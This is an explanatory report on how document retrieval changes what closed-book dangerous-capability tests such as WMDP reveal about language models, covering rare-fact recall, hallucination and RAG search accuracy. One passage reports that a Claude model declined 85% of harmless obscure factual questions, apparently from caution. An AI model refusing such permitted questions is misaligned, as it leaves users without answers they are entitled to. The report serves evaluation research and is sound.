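# How document retrieval changes what dangerous-capability tests of language models show

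## What does a closed-book test measure, and why does it matter?

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test large language models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or other weapon. Much of this testing is closed-book, meaning that the model answers questions on hazardous or nearly hazardous subjects from memory, with no documents or internet access. Many of the products people use can also search the web and answer from the pages they find. A closed-book test therefore covers one component of such a product and may understate what the whole product can do.

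### One question under three conditions

Suppose the results section of a little-read paper on mosses reports what share of spores germinated after a year in a freezer, and no other document repeats the figure. A tester can ask a language model for that figure in three ways.

In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question, so a correct answer has to come from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state using only its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In an open-book test, the tester pastes the paper containing the answer into the model's input, so the model only has to locate the right line and read it correctly. In a live-search test, the model gets a search tool and must first find the paper, on the web or in a fixed collection. Products commonly handle such questions through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents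 and adds them to the model's input before it answers, without changing its weights.

A wrong answer suggests a different problem in each test condition. When the model answers from memory, its weights probably do not store the fact, or store it too weakly for the model to state it. When the paper is in the input, the model has misread it or reasoned incorrectly. When the model has a search tool, the search may have missed the paper, or the model may have found it and misread it.

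*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a literature-search service for the life sciences, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did with and without web search on 91 real questions from LitQA2. These are narrow factual questions whose answers are in a paper's full text but not its abstract. The model got 17.6% right from memory, or about 16 of the 91. With web search it got 70.3% right, or about 64, and abstained on roughly seven. It never abstained when answering from memory, and it was wrong about 75 times.

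The gap is large partly because of how people write such questions. Those in LitQA3, the successor set in *LABBench2* (2026), also require finding a specific paper and reasoning over its full text. Search would add much less on a test of textbook biology. But for this narrow type of knowledge, anyone who saw only the 17.6% score would have badly underestimated what GPT-5.4 could do with an ordinary search tool.

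### The standard hazard exam

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) uses the same closed-book format as the harmless moss question, but on dangerous subjects, and it has become the standard public exam of its type. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the benchmark with Scale AI, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and a long list of universities and companies, for more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants first drew up threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to get through. They then wrote questions that an attacker might face at those stages, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

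Every question has four answer options, so blind guessing earns 25%. In the original set-up, the software compared the scores the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as its answer. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, the exam takes little computing and leaves almost no way to refuse, though multiple choice also lets models earn marks through shortcuts. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions in 2024, so the exam was already far from hard for the best models of that time.

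An early version of the benchmark had 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them in biology, while *The WMDP Benchmark* as published in conference proceedings has 3,668. Much of the difference comes from April 2024, when, according to the project's update notes (mirrored by Ecosyste.ms), the team removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. The notes include thanks to people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The current version has 1,273 questions in biology, 408 in chemistry and 1,987 in cybersecurity.

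Li and colleagues wrote these as hazard-proxy questions, which are close to dangerous knowledge but which experts judged safe enough to use in testing. They left out weapon recipes and other truly dangerous facts because a public exam containing them would help the people it was meant to guard against. Each question concerns a precursor of the hazardous knowledge, a neighboring topic, or a single component. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers assessed the whole set against US export-control rules.

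Because of this caution, the writers drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers, and they describe parts of the material as knowledge that a low-skilled person could find through routine online searching. For many questions, then, anyone can download a document that contains the answer. A model that fails such a question from memory may still find the answer with a single search.

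Li and colleagues checked whether their proxy questions give similar results to questions that contain sensitive information. They had set aside 122 such questions while writing the biology section. They tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both the public and the withheld questions, before and after "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. On the public biology questions, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, both close to guessing. Accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning.

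This is reasonable evidence that recall of the proxy facts tracks recall of the sensitive ones, but it comes from two models, both small by today's standards, and a single unlearning method. Both sets of questions were closed-book, so the comparison doesn't show what either model could have done with a relevant paper in its input.

### From exam score to release decision

WMDP is still widely used. *BioTIER*, a SecureBio paper (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), describes its biology section as widely adopted, both as a proxy for the capacity to assist misuse and as a target for unlearning research. The exam is also available as a ready-made module in a UK government library of tests (Inspect Evals, *WMDP*), so a developer can run it with little effort.

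Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is the clearest example of how developers use these scores. Meta wanted to release the weights of a 32-billion-parameter coding model (CWM) for anyone to download, and compared it with three models whose weights were already public. On WMDP's biology questions, CWM scored 78.1%, against 83.2% for Qwen3-Coder, 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. It also scored at or below the level of its peers on the other chemical and biological tests, about ten in all, and Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

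That argument compares models with each other, so it still holds if a search tool raises every model's score by a similar amount. A model that trailed its peers from memory will still not be ahead of them with documents. But Meta's own results show that a tool can also narrow the gap. Meta ran LitQA2, a set of harmless questions, once from memory and once with a RAG tool loaded with all the papers behind the questions. The tool raised scores dramatically and brought CWM roughly level with Qwen3-Coder. Meta remarks that good tools may mask differences between models. It reports no run with retrieval for WMDP, whose questions are hazard-related.

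The more fragile argument makes an absolute claim, that a model with a low score cannot supply the knowledge. Li and colleagues give a careful version of it, writing that low-scoring models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They do not conclude that a high-scoring model can help, because a model may hold the facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires. They also suggest that a score above some threshold could trigger fuller evaluation, such as adversarial testing by biosecurity experts. A model that scored below the threshold would then not receive that evaluation.

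Strong recall on a closed-book test does not necessarily lead to a high risk rating. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the company's open-weight model Beam answered each biological knowledge question in a single turn without tools. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the best of 13 open models and nearly double the 31% reference figure for expert biologists. Reflection AI still rated Beam's effect on biological-weapons risk as "Limited", the same rating it gave for chemical weapons, cyber offense and loss of control.

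Ratings of this kind can affect whether and how a model is deployed. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, among others, to place models in colored zones. Green permits routine deployment with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. The lab could not rule out yellow for most of the models it tested on biology and chemistry. A test that understates what a system can provide could put it in too permissive a zone.

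### What a low score can support

Underneath the absolute argument lie claims about three different things: the model, the product built around it, and the person using the product.

The claim about the model is that its weights do not hold certain facts. WMDP tests this claim fairly directly, within the limits of multiple choice, and it is the right claim to test when checking whether unlearning has worked.

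A claim about the product also covers the model's search tools, its training to refuse certain requests and any filters the company has added. A closed-book score can be too low as a measure of what the product will tell a user, because search may supply a fact that the weights lack, as it did for GPT-5.4 on the paper questions. The score can also be too high, because refusals and filters may hold back a fact that the model knows. The developer of an open-weight model such as CWM or Beam does not control the final system, since anyone who downloads the weights can attach a search tool.

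Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with the model, compared with the resources they would otherwise have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, uses "public tools alone" as the comparison, which in its experiment meant a conventional search engine. The choice of comparison matters for retrieval because, if a system can find a fact in a public paper, a patient person may be able to find the same paper without the system. Retrieval can therefore greatly increase what a product can provide while adding much less to what its user can do.

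Different claims need different tests. Marshall and colleagues class WMDP-Bio as a knowledge benchmark, separate from tests of applied tasks such as literature search or protocol troubleshooting, tests of whether a model refuses, and trials that measure whether people perform better with AI help. A closed-book exam costs much less to run than any of the others, which helps explain why researchers so often have to rely on its results instead.

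Most of the evidence on all three claims concerns biology. Gupta and colleagues note that the early controlled trials focused on it, although their own study also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. One reason is the scale of the possible harm. Li and colleagues built their biology section mainly around agents that spread from person to person, which could cause a pandemic. Another reason is what testers can safely do. In cybersecurity, they can let a model attack a practice machine and see whether it gets in, as Meta did with CWM. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent experiment with a dangerous pathogen, so testers rely more on question sets and harmless stand-ins in biology. Chemistry has received less attention than either field, and the only chemistry test in Meta's assessment was WMDP's 408 questions.

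## Why do language models fail to recall rare facts?

Language models pick up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, software feeds the model passages from websites, books and papers, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. If one passage is the results section of the moss paper, a single adjustment makes the germination figure slightly more probable after the name of that moss. Adjustments for billions of other passages then change the same weights in other directions.

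*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that each time a fact appears in training, the probability the model assigns to it rises a little. The gain then decays along a power law, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A fact repeated on thousands of pages appears again before the last gain has faded, so the gains add up. The moss figure appears only once, so its gain fades for the rest of training, and by the end the correct number may be hardly more probable than any other plausible percentage. Chang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why models do badly on long-tail facts, those that appear in very few training documents.

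*LMEnt* (2025), a set of research tools for tracing what models learn from which documents, includes an experiment that compared snapshots of a model taken 20,000 training steps apart. How often a fact appeared in the training data between the snapshots did not fully explain whether the model gained or lost it. *LMEnt* suggests that when a fact first appears, and how documents refer to the people and things involved, may also matter.

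### Counting the documents behind a question

Most later work on the problem starts from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used models whose training text is public, so they could count how many training documents covered each quiz question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To do this for every question, they ran name-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

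Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when ten training documents were relevant and more than 55% when 10,000 were. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but all did poorly on questions with few relevant documents.

The count of relevant documents is rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their software had marked as relevant, only a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% had some useful information. Still, it mattered whether the two names appeared together. Among questions whose two names, such as Dante and Florence, appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy, so models can fail to recall obscure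 facts even about a famous subject.

Models might fail on questions about rare facts because those questions are harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human accuracy on Natural Questions, another standard question set. Unlike the models, people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the human raters could see the Wikipedia text that contained the answer. Their scores show that these questions are easy to answer from a page, but are weak evidence of whether people would remember the answers.

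A retraining experiment gives better evidence that relevant documents in the training data improve a model's accuracy. Researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web dataset. They picked 100 questions from each range of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained another model of the same kind on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had had only a few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The deletions removed about 30% of the dataset, so the second model had less training and was slightly worse in general. That may explain part of the drop, but the result still supports a causal link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy.

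### How large would a model have to be?

Kandpal and colleagues also asked what it would take to fix the problem by building bigger models. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy followed a straight line against the logarithm of its size:

accuracy = *a* × log₁₀(parameters) + *b*

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. This trend line fits the BLOOM models very closely (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). If the trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match humans or a strong system with access to documents. The paper's introduction gives the number as one quadrillion (10¹⁵). The thousandfold gap may be because trend lines for other models and question sets gave different estimates. Both numbers are far beyond the model sizes used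 to fit the line.

Training on more data of the same kind also looked unpromising. Facts that were rare in one of the five training datasets were nearly always rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so another large collection of web pages would mostly add mentions of facts that were already common. But giving the model the right paragraph along with the question greatly raised accuracy.

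In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached an even more pessimistic conclusion about scale, finding that larger models improved almost entirely on questions about popular subjects. They used the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject to estimate how much people write about it, which is easier than searching training data. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a film or what job a person had. GPT-3 (davinci-003) answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, while much smaller models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%.

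Even these low scores may overstate how much the models recall. Mallen and colleagues noticed that some answers are easy to guess, such as a person's nationality from their name.

### Room in the weights

Limited storage space explains less of this failure than one might expect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a model can hold by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people, including their birth dates, universities and employers. Because the facts were random, the models could not infer them and had to store them. The amount of information in such facts can be calculated exactly in bits. For example, specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates in their data takes about 16 bits.

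In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) reports that Morris and colleagues later put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By either estimate, even a small modern model has room for an enormous number of obscure facts.

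Facts must appear many times in training to fill that space. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter. It fell much further when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with useless text, which is also common on the web. With seven parts junk to one part useful text, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge if each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3 times less if each appeared 1,000 times. Marking the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The source of a fact can therefore affect how well a model stores it. Even the rare facts in this experiment, with 100 appearances each, were far more common than a figure in a little-read paper.

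### From a missing fact to a wrong answer

A model that lacks a fact often gives a confident-sounding false answer instead of saying that it does not know, an error known as hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. GPT-5.4 also guessed instead of abstaining when it answered the previous section's narrow paper questions from memory.

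Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical argument that pretraining makes some errors of this type unavoidable. They turn the language model into a judge of statements. If the model gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the judge calls it valid, and otherwise it calls it an error. They then consider how this judge would do on a mixture of half true statements and half plausible false ones. The two error rates are linked by an inequality:

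share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

For birthdays, the ratio of true to false statements is tiny, since every correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. If the training data never mentioned someone's birthday, nothing distinguishes the true date from the others, so the judge's error rate is near one half. Because the other two terms are small, the inequality then implies that nearly everything the model generates about such birthdays is false.

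An old statistical method, Good–Turing estimation, can be used to estimate how many facts are in this position. It takes the share of observations that occurred exactly once in a sample as an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) used this method to link hallucination to facts that appear once in the training data, and the 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

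A finished model need not have this error rate, because later training can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training often fails to do so because of how tests are usually scored. Most benchmarks give no marks for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so a model that guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

Kalai and Vempala also considered which facts are likely to appear only once. Most titles of scientific papers appear more than once because other papers cite them, so there is no purely statistical reason for a model to invent titles. Public meeting notes, by contrast, contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. A scientific paper can contain both types of fact. The title of the moss paper may appear in dozens of reference lists, while its germination figure appears only in its results section.

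### How far have newer models closed the gap?

Models have grown much larger since BLOOM. Li, of Pine AI, tested 201 of them on about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as the year a bridge opened or the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. Among 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points (R² = 0.91). The log-linear trend that Kandpal and colleagues found in one model family therefore also holds across models from 19 developers.

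Newer models were no better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. Their scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that reward reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Improved training methods have made small models much better at reasoning without giving them many more facts.

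Among the strongest commercial models, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. Commercial models still differed on obscure questions, with GPT-5.5 scoring 67.4% in the sixth tier and the older GPT-5 scoring 43.9%. In the seventh tier, the best models scored only 22% to 28%, and Li warns that some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Scores there are low partly because Li sorted questions by which of six reference models could answer them, and the seventh tier contains the questions that even the strongest of the six could not answer.

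How much model size helps with "rare" facts depends on how rare they are, which may explain why the two older studies disagreed about scale. Among open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 30 points in the fourth tier but only about 2 in the seventh.

This is a single-author company preprint, and Li says an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Outside reviewers found a scoring discrepancy in an earlier version, which Li has corrected. The relation between model size and recall looks reliable because it holds under several scoring rules, but the scores of individual models are less reliable.

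The outlook for facts from Wikipedia is much better than the old extrapolation implied. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research paper by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts and separated two reasons for failure. A model's weights may not hold the fact, or they may hold it in a form that the question doesn't bring out. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. The fact counted as known only if the model also correctly answered four plain questions about it, two of them in reverse. For instance, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club.

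GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about 26% to 34% of them. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, the failures fell to 11% or 12%.

Obscurity reduced recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. Thinking raised these figures to about 83% and 96%.

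About three years earlier, GPT-3 had scored 19% on PopQA's least popular questions. The two tests use different questions and scoring methods, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a change this large is hard to explain by the test alone. It also came far sooner than the 2023 extrapolation would suggest. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.5's size, but Li roughly estimates it at 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. Even the top of that range is less than one-sixtieth of the lower of Kandpal and colleagues' two figures. Neither new study reran Kandpal and colleagues' questions, so nobody has tested the extrapolation directly.

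Wikipedia is also a favorable source for testing recall. Calderon and colleagues chose it partly because developers probably prioritize it in training, and they caution that their findings may not apply to other material. Even a page with few readers may appear many times in the training data, as copies, translations and summaries. The germination figure has not been repeated in this way. Thinking also does little to recover facts that a model hasn't stored. In the Google study, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the strongest models had stored but couldn't directly recall, but only 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Li found that thinking no longer helped with the most obscure tier of facts.

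Li also found that models recall some facts about a subject more often than others. For the best-known institutions and places in the set, models gave the correct name 73% of the time and the correct founding or opening year 47% of the time. They recalled journals' founding years more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and towns' founding years much less often. Li attributes this to models needing many documents that state the particular fact. Li argues that citations repeat details about journals, while a town's founding date appears in one paragraph of its history. Li inferred this from indirect measures such as page views, without counting training documents, but it agrees with what Kandpal and colleagues found by counting them.

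### Where a hazard test's questions come from

The same reasoning applies to hazard-related questions. A model's recall of a detail depends on how many documents state it, and the fame of the source paper is a poor guide to that number. Reviews, textbooks and news stories may repeat a well-known study's main finding thousands of times, while a measurement from its supplementary files appears nowhere else. A frontier model will probably recall the finding but may well miss the measurement, and a search tool could then make a large difference.

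Models' scores without search give some idea of how much an existing test depends on rare facts. GPT-4 got 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions in 2024. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 75% of them. Many of these questions came from research papers, but evidently either most of them don't depend on facts found in only one paper, or the answer options give too much away. Search could have raised GPT-4's score by at most 18 points, and Llama 4 Maverick's score of 86.4% by less than 14. On LitQA2, which asks narrow questions about research papers, web search raised GPT-5.4's score by more than 50 points.

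Even if documents could raise a model's score only slightly, they could make a larger difference to what the model can provide. The questions that a strong model still misses probably include the most obscure ones, and a single missing detail can matter more than several familiar facts. But on a test of this sort, a strong model can have missed at most a modest share of the answers for lack of documents.

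A test's format can also distort its measure of what a model remembers. WMDP's original set-up does not let the model reason before answering, so the test may miss facts that the model could recall with some reasoning. But a multiple-choice score may also include facts that the model could not have stated unprompted. Calderon and colleagues found that models which struggled to produce answers to reversed questions had no such trouble picking them from a list.

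On tests with written answers, a refusal can also look like ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's harmless questions, against 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the time and 3.7 Sonnet 15%. Li thinks most of the difference reflects caution, though the scores alone can't prove that Sonnet 4 still knew the answers. Testing a helpful-only model, a research version trained to answer without refusing, removes much of this uncertainty.

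A frontier model's closed-book score should be fairly close to its score with documents if the questions cover material that textbooks and reviews repeat. If the questions ask for details from the methods sections of little-cited papers, a low score mainly shows that the model hasn't memorized those papers, and it may still be able to answer with them in its input.

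## How does retrieval supply a missing fact, and when does it fail?

A model that never stored the moss paper's germination figure can still state it if the sentence containing it is in the model's input. The model predicts each word of its answer from all the text in its input, so a figure there can become the most probable next word even if training left almost no trace of it. The hard part is finding a few hundred relevant words among millions of documents.

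### From a question to a passage

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) divides the basic form of RAG into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software converts PDFs, web pages and other files into plain text and splits it into chunks, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The moss paper might yield forty chunks, one of which contains the figure. A badly placed cut can separate the figure from the name of the moss, so some systems overlap the chunks or attach details such as the paper's title to each one.

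When a question arrives, software scores the chunks for relevance. One common method, BM25, compares words. In simplified form, it adds up the following quantity for every word in the question:

rarity × *f* ÷ (*f* + *k* × *L*)

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and *k* is a constant, often about 1.2. *L* corrects for length, and equals 1 for a chunk of average length and more for longer ones. Rarity is roughly the logarithm of the total number of chunks divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million chunks, a Latin moss name that occurs in 100 of them has a rarity of ln(10,000), or 9.2, while "year", which occurs in 200,000, has a rarity of ln(5), or 1.6. A match on the moss name counts nearly six times as much as a match on "year". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so in a chunk of average length ten occurrences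 count only about twice as much as one.

Another common method compares meanings. An embedding model, usually separate from the model that answers, turns the question and each chunk into lists of numbers called vectors. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector, *q*, and the chunk's vector, *d*:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*d*|)

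The software calculates *q* · *d* by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The lengths of the vectors are |*q*| and |*d*|. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The vectors used in retrieval have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

BM25 won't match "freezer" in a question to "cold storage" in a paper. Embeddings can, but they may also give a high score to a paper about the same experiment on a different moss. Some systems use both methods.

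The software then ranks the chunks and keeps the best few, sometimes after a slower model has checked the order. It gives these chunks and the question to the answering model, which writes the answer. Gao and colleagues note that irrelevant text dilutes the model's focus on the key details, so adding every chunk that looks relevant can make the answer worse.

### Searching more than once

A system that searches only once can try only one wording. If a question describes the moss only as the species that covers a certain lava field, the system must first find the moss's name and then search for its germination figure. In agentic search, the model writes a query, reads the results and, if they don't answer the question, uses what it has learned to search again.

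*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes an early system of this type, PaperQA2. It splits RAG into separate tools, so the model can revise a search or examine draft answers before choosing one. Commercial models now do something similar. OpenAI (2025) says its o3 model uses tools, including web search, while reasoning.

Librarian, the literature service described in *EMBL AI Librarian*, gets some of the same benefit from a single round of searching. A language model turns the question into seven complementary queries for Europe PMC, a public search engine for the life sciences, and each query can return up to 50 papers. Librarian uses BM25 to choose up to 16 paragraphs from each paper whose full text it can read, and the language model then picks out the relevant sentences. If a question needs a second round, Librarian leaves that to the AI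 agent using the service.

Librarian keeps no embeddings of its own. Storing them takes a lot of space (one scientific system's collection is about 744 gigabytes), and *EMBL AI Librarian* cites recent studies in which a capable model using several keyword queries matched or beat embedding search on scientific tests.

A test of 419 claims about interactions between proteins suggests how much repeated searching can add. Agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to decide whether the literature supported each claim, refuted it or left it uncertain. One agent judged the results from two standard literature search services in a single step and agreed with the experts' verdict on 51% of claims. Another could search the same services repeatedly until it had enough evidence, and it agreed on 75%. The second agent also extracted relevant facts from the full text of papers, so repeated searching probably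 explains only part of the gain.

### Finding a fact and using it

After their work on rare facts, Kandpal and colleagues ran two retrieval experiments that separate finding a fact from using it. They tested the GPT-Neo family of open models, which have up to 20 billion parameters, on Natural Questions.

In the first experiment, Kandpal and colleagues gave models each question along with the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the correct answer. Accuracy rose greatly, especially for rare facts. Models usually do worse on rare facts, but here they did slightly better on questions with few relevant training documents than on those with many, as people had when given the page. The researchers suggest this is because questions about rare facts tend to be simpler and the Wikipedia pages behind them tend to be shorter.

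In the second experiment, the system had to find the text. BM25 selected three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, and the models again beat their closed-book scores at every level of rarity, with the largest gains on rare facts. But BM25 was somewhat less likely to find a paragraph with the answer when the fact was rare, possibly because Wikipedia repeats common facts in several places, which gives a search more chances to find them. Even the rare facts were in Wikipedia, so this test was easier than searching for something that may not be in the collection.

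A simple formula combines the two steps:

*A* = *p* · *u* + (1 − *p*) · *m*

*A* is the model's accuracy with retrieval. The search finds a passage containing the answer with probability *p*, and the model then uses the passage correctly with probability *u*. Otherwise, the model answers from memory and is right with probability *m*, its closed-book accuracy. The formula assumes that a failed search leaves *m* unchanged.

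In one invented case, a model recalls a common fact without searching 80% of the time, a search finds the fact 95% of the time, and the model uses the retrieved passage correctly 95% of the time. In a second invented case, the fact is rare, so the model recalls it only 10% of the time. A search finds it 70% of the time, and the model uses the passage correctly 90% of the time.

Common fact: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.94

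Rare fact: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

Retrieval raises accuracy on the common fact from 80% to about 94%, and on the rare fact from 10% to 66%. The rare fact gains four times as much, even though the search finds it less often. Subtracting *m* from both sides of the formula shows why:

gain = *p* × (*u* − *m*)

The benefit of retrieval depends on how much more accurately a model answers with the relevant document than without it. For rare facts the difference is large, so even an unreliable search helps a lot.

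The formula also connects the three test conditions. A closed-book test measures *m*, an open-book test measures *u* because the tester has already found the document, and a live-search test measures *A*. A tester who runs all three on the same questions can estimate *p*, and so tell whether a low live-search score comes from poor searching or poor reading.

### How much does search add in practice?

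For general knowledge, search now supplies most of the facts that a model can't recall. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 questions with short factual answers, OpenAI found that o3 without browsing answered 49% correctly and the rest wrongly. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that o3 with browsing answered 95.4% correctly and 4.6% wrongly. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, browsing raised o3's accuracy from 59% to 96.6%.

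By the formula, a model would have to find the answer to about 91% of the SimpleQA questions to go from 49% to 95.4%, even if it never misread a page. It may find some of those answers in copies of SimpleQA itself, since the test's questions and answers are online. But most of the questions ask for facts that ordinary web pages state, so this probably explains little of the 46-point gain.

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* introduced a harder test, LitQA2, which has 248 multiple-choice questions about scientific details. It is now part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Ideally, each answer appears only once in the scientific literature. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly. It declined to answer about 22% for lack of information and was right on 85.2% of the rest.

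Two years later, *EMBL AI Librarian* gave GPT-5.4 a version of the test without answer options. The model answered 17.6% of the questions correctly from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with Librarian. Both tools clearly improved on memory, but Librarian's advantage over web search is uncertain because the difference is only about eight of the 91 questions.

In this experiment's retrieval runs, GPT-5.4 was told to answer only from the retrieved evidence and to abstain if that evidence was insufficient. Because it couldn't fall back on memory, the formula for its accuracy reduces to *p* × *u*, apart from lucky guesses. Since neither number can exceed 1, each must have been at least 0.70 with web search and at least 0.79 with Librarian. Frontier models are evidently good at both finding and reading this type of paper when the text is available.

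Newer tests make the task more realistic. LitQA3, the successor in *LABBench2*, has 168 questions that all require written answers. Web search and other tools substantially improved frontier models' scores on it, and on new sets of questions about patents and clinical trials. *LitTraceQA* (2026) separately checks whether a system finds the right paper, locates the evidence and gives the right answer. It has nearly 5,000 questions about some 4,900 papers, and records how hard each question is to answer without documents. So far, 55 examples are public, and retrieval systems have yet to be tested on it. Those tests could show directly how much of the remaining error comes from each step.

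### Missing text

Retrieval fails when the search tool can't reach the text that contains the fact. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, includes a paper-finding tool with its own search index. For 114 of 199 LitQA2 questions, the index held only the abstract of the relevant paper. The question writers had deliberately chosen facts that are not in the abstract, so a system could find the right paper and still not find the answer.

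*AstaBench* bases its main LitQA2 results on the questions whose papers its index held in full. *EMBL AI Librarian* also kept only questions whose papers Europe PMC has in full text, and notes that its service cannot read some paywalled papers. This is a fair way to compare search tools, but it leaves out one of the main reasons searches fail, which is that the tool cannot read the full paper. If a system had full text for only 85 of the 199 questions, as in *AstaBench*, and answered those with Librarian's 78.9% accuracy and the rest with GPT-5.4's 17.6% accuracy from memory, it would get about 44% right overall. This estimate is rough because the two accuracy figures come from a different selection of questions, and a system with web access might find free copies of some of the missing papers.

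Text can also be available but in a format that software handles badly. Even with web search, models in *LABBench2* did much worse on questions about papers' supplementary files than on questions about their main text. The paper suggests that the variety of formats may be the cause, since supplements can be spreadsheets, images or PDFs. Specialized databases were among the hardest sources, because a model has to navigate unfamiliar record structures and tell apart entries with similar names. Librarian doesn't read figures or supplements.

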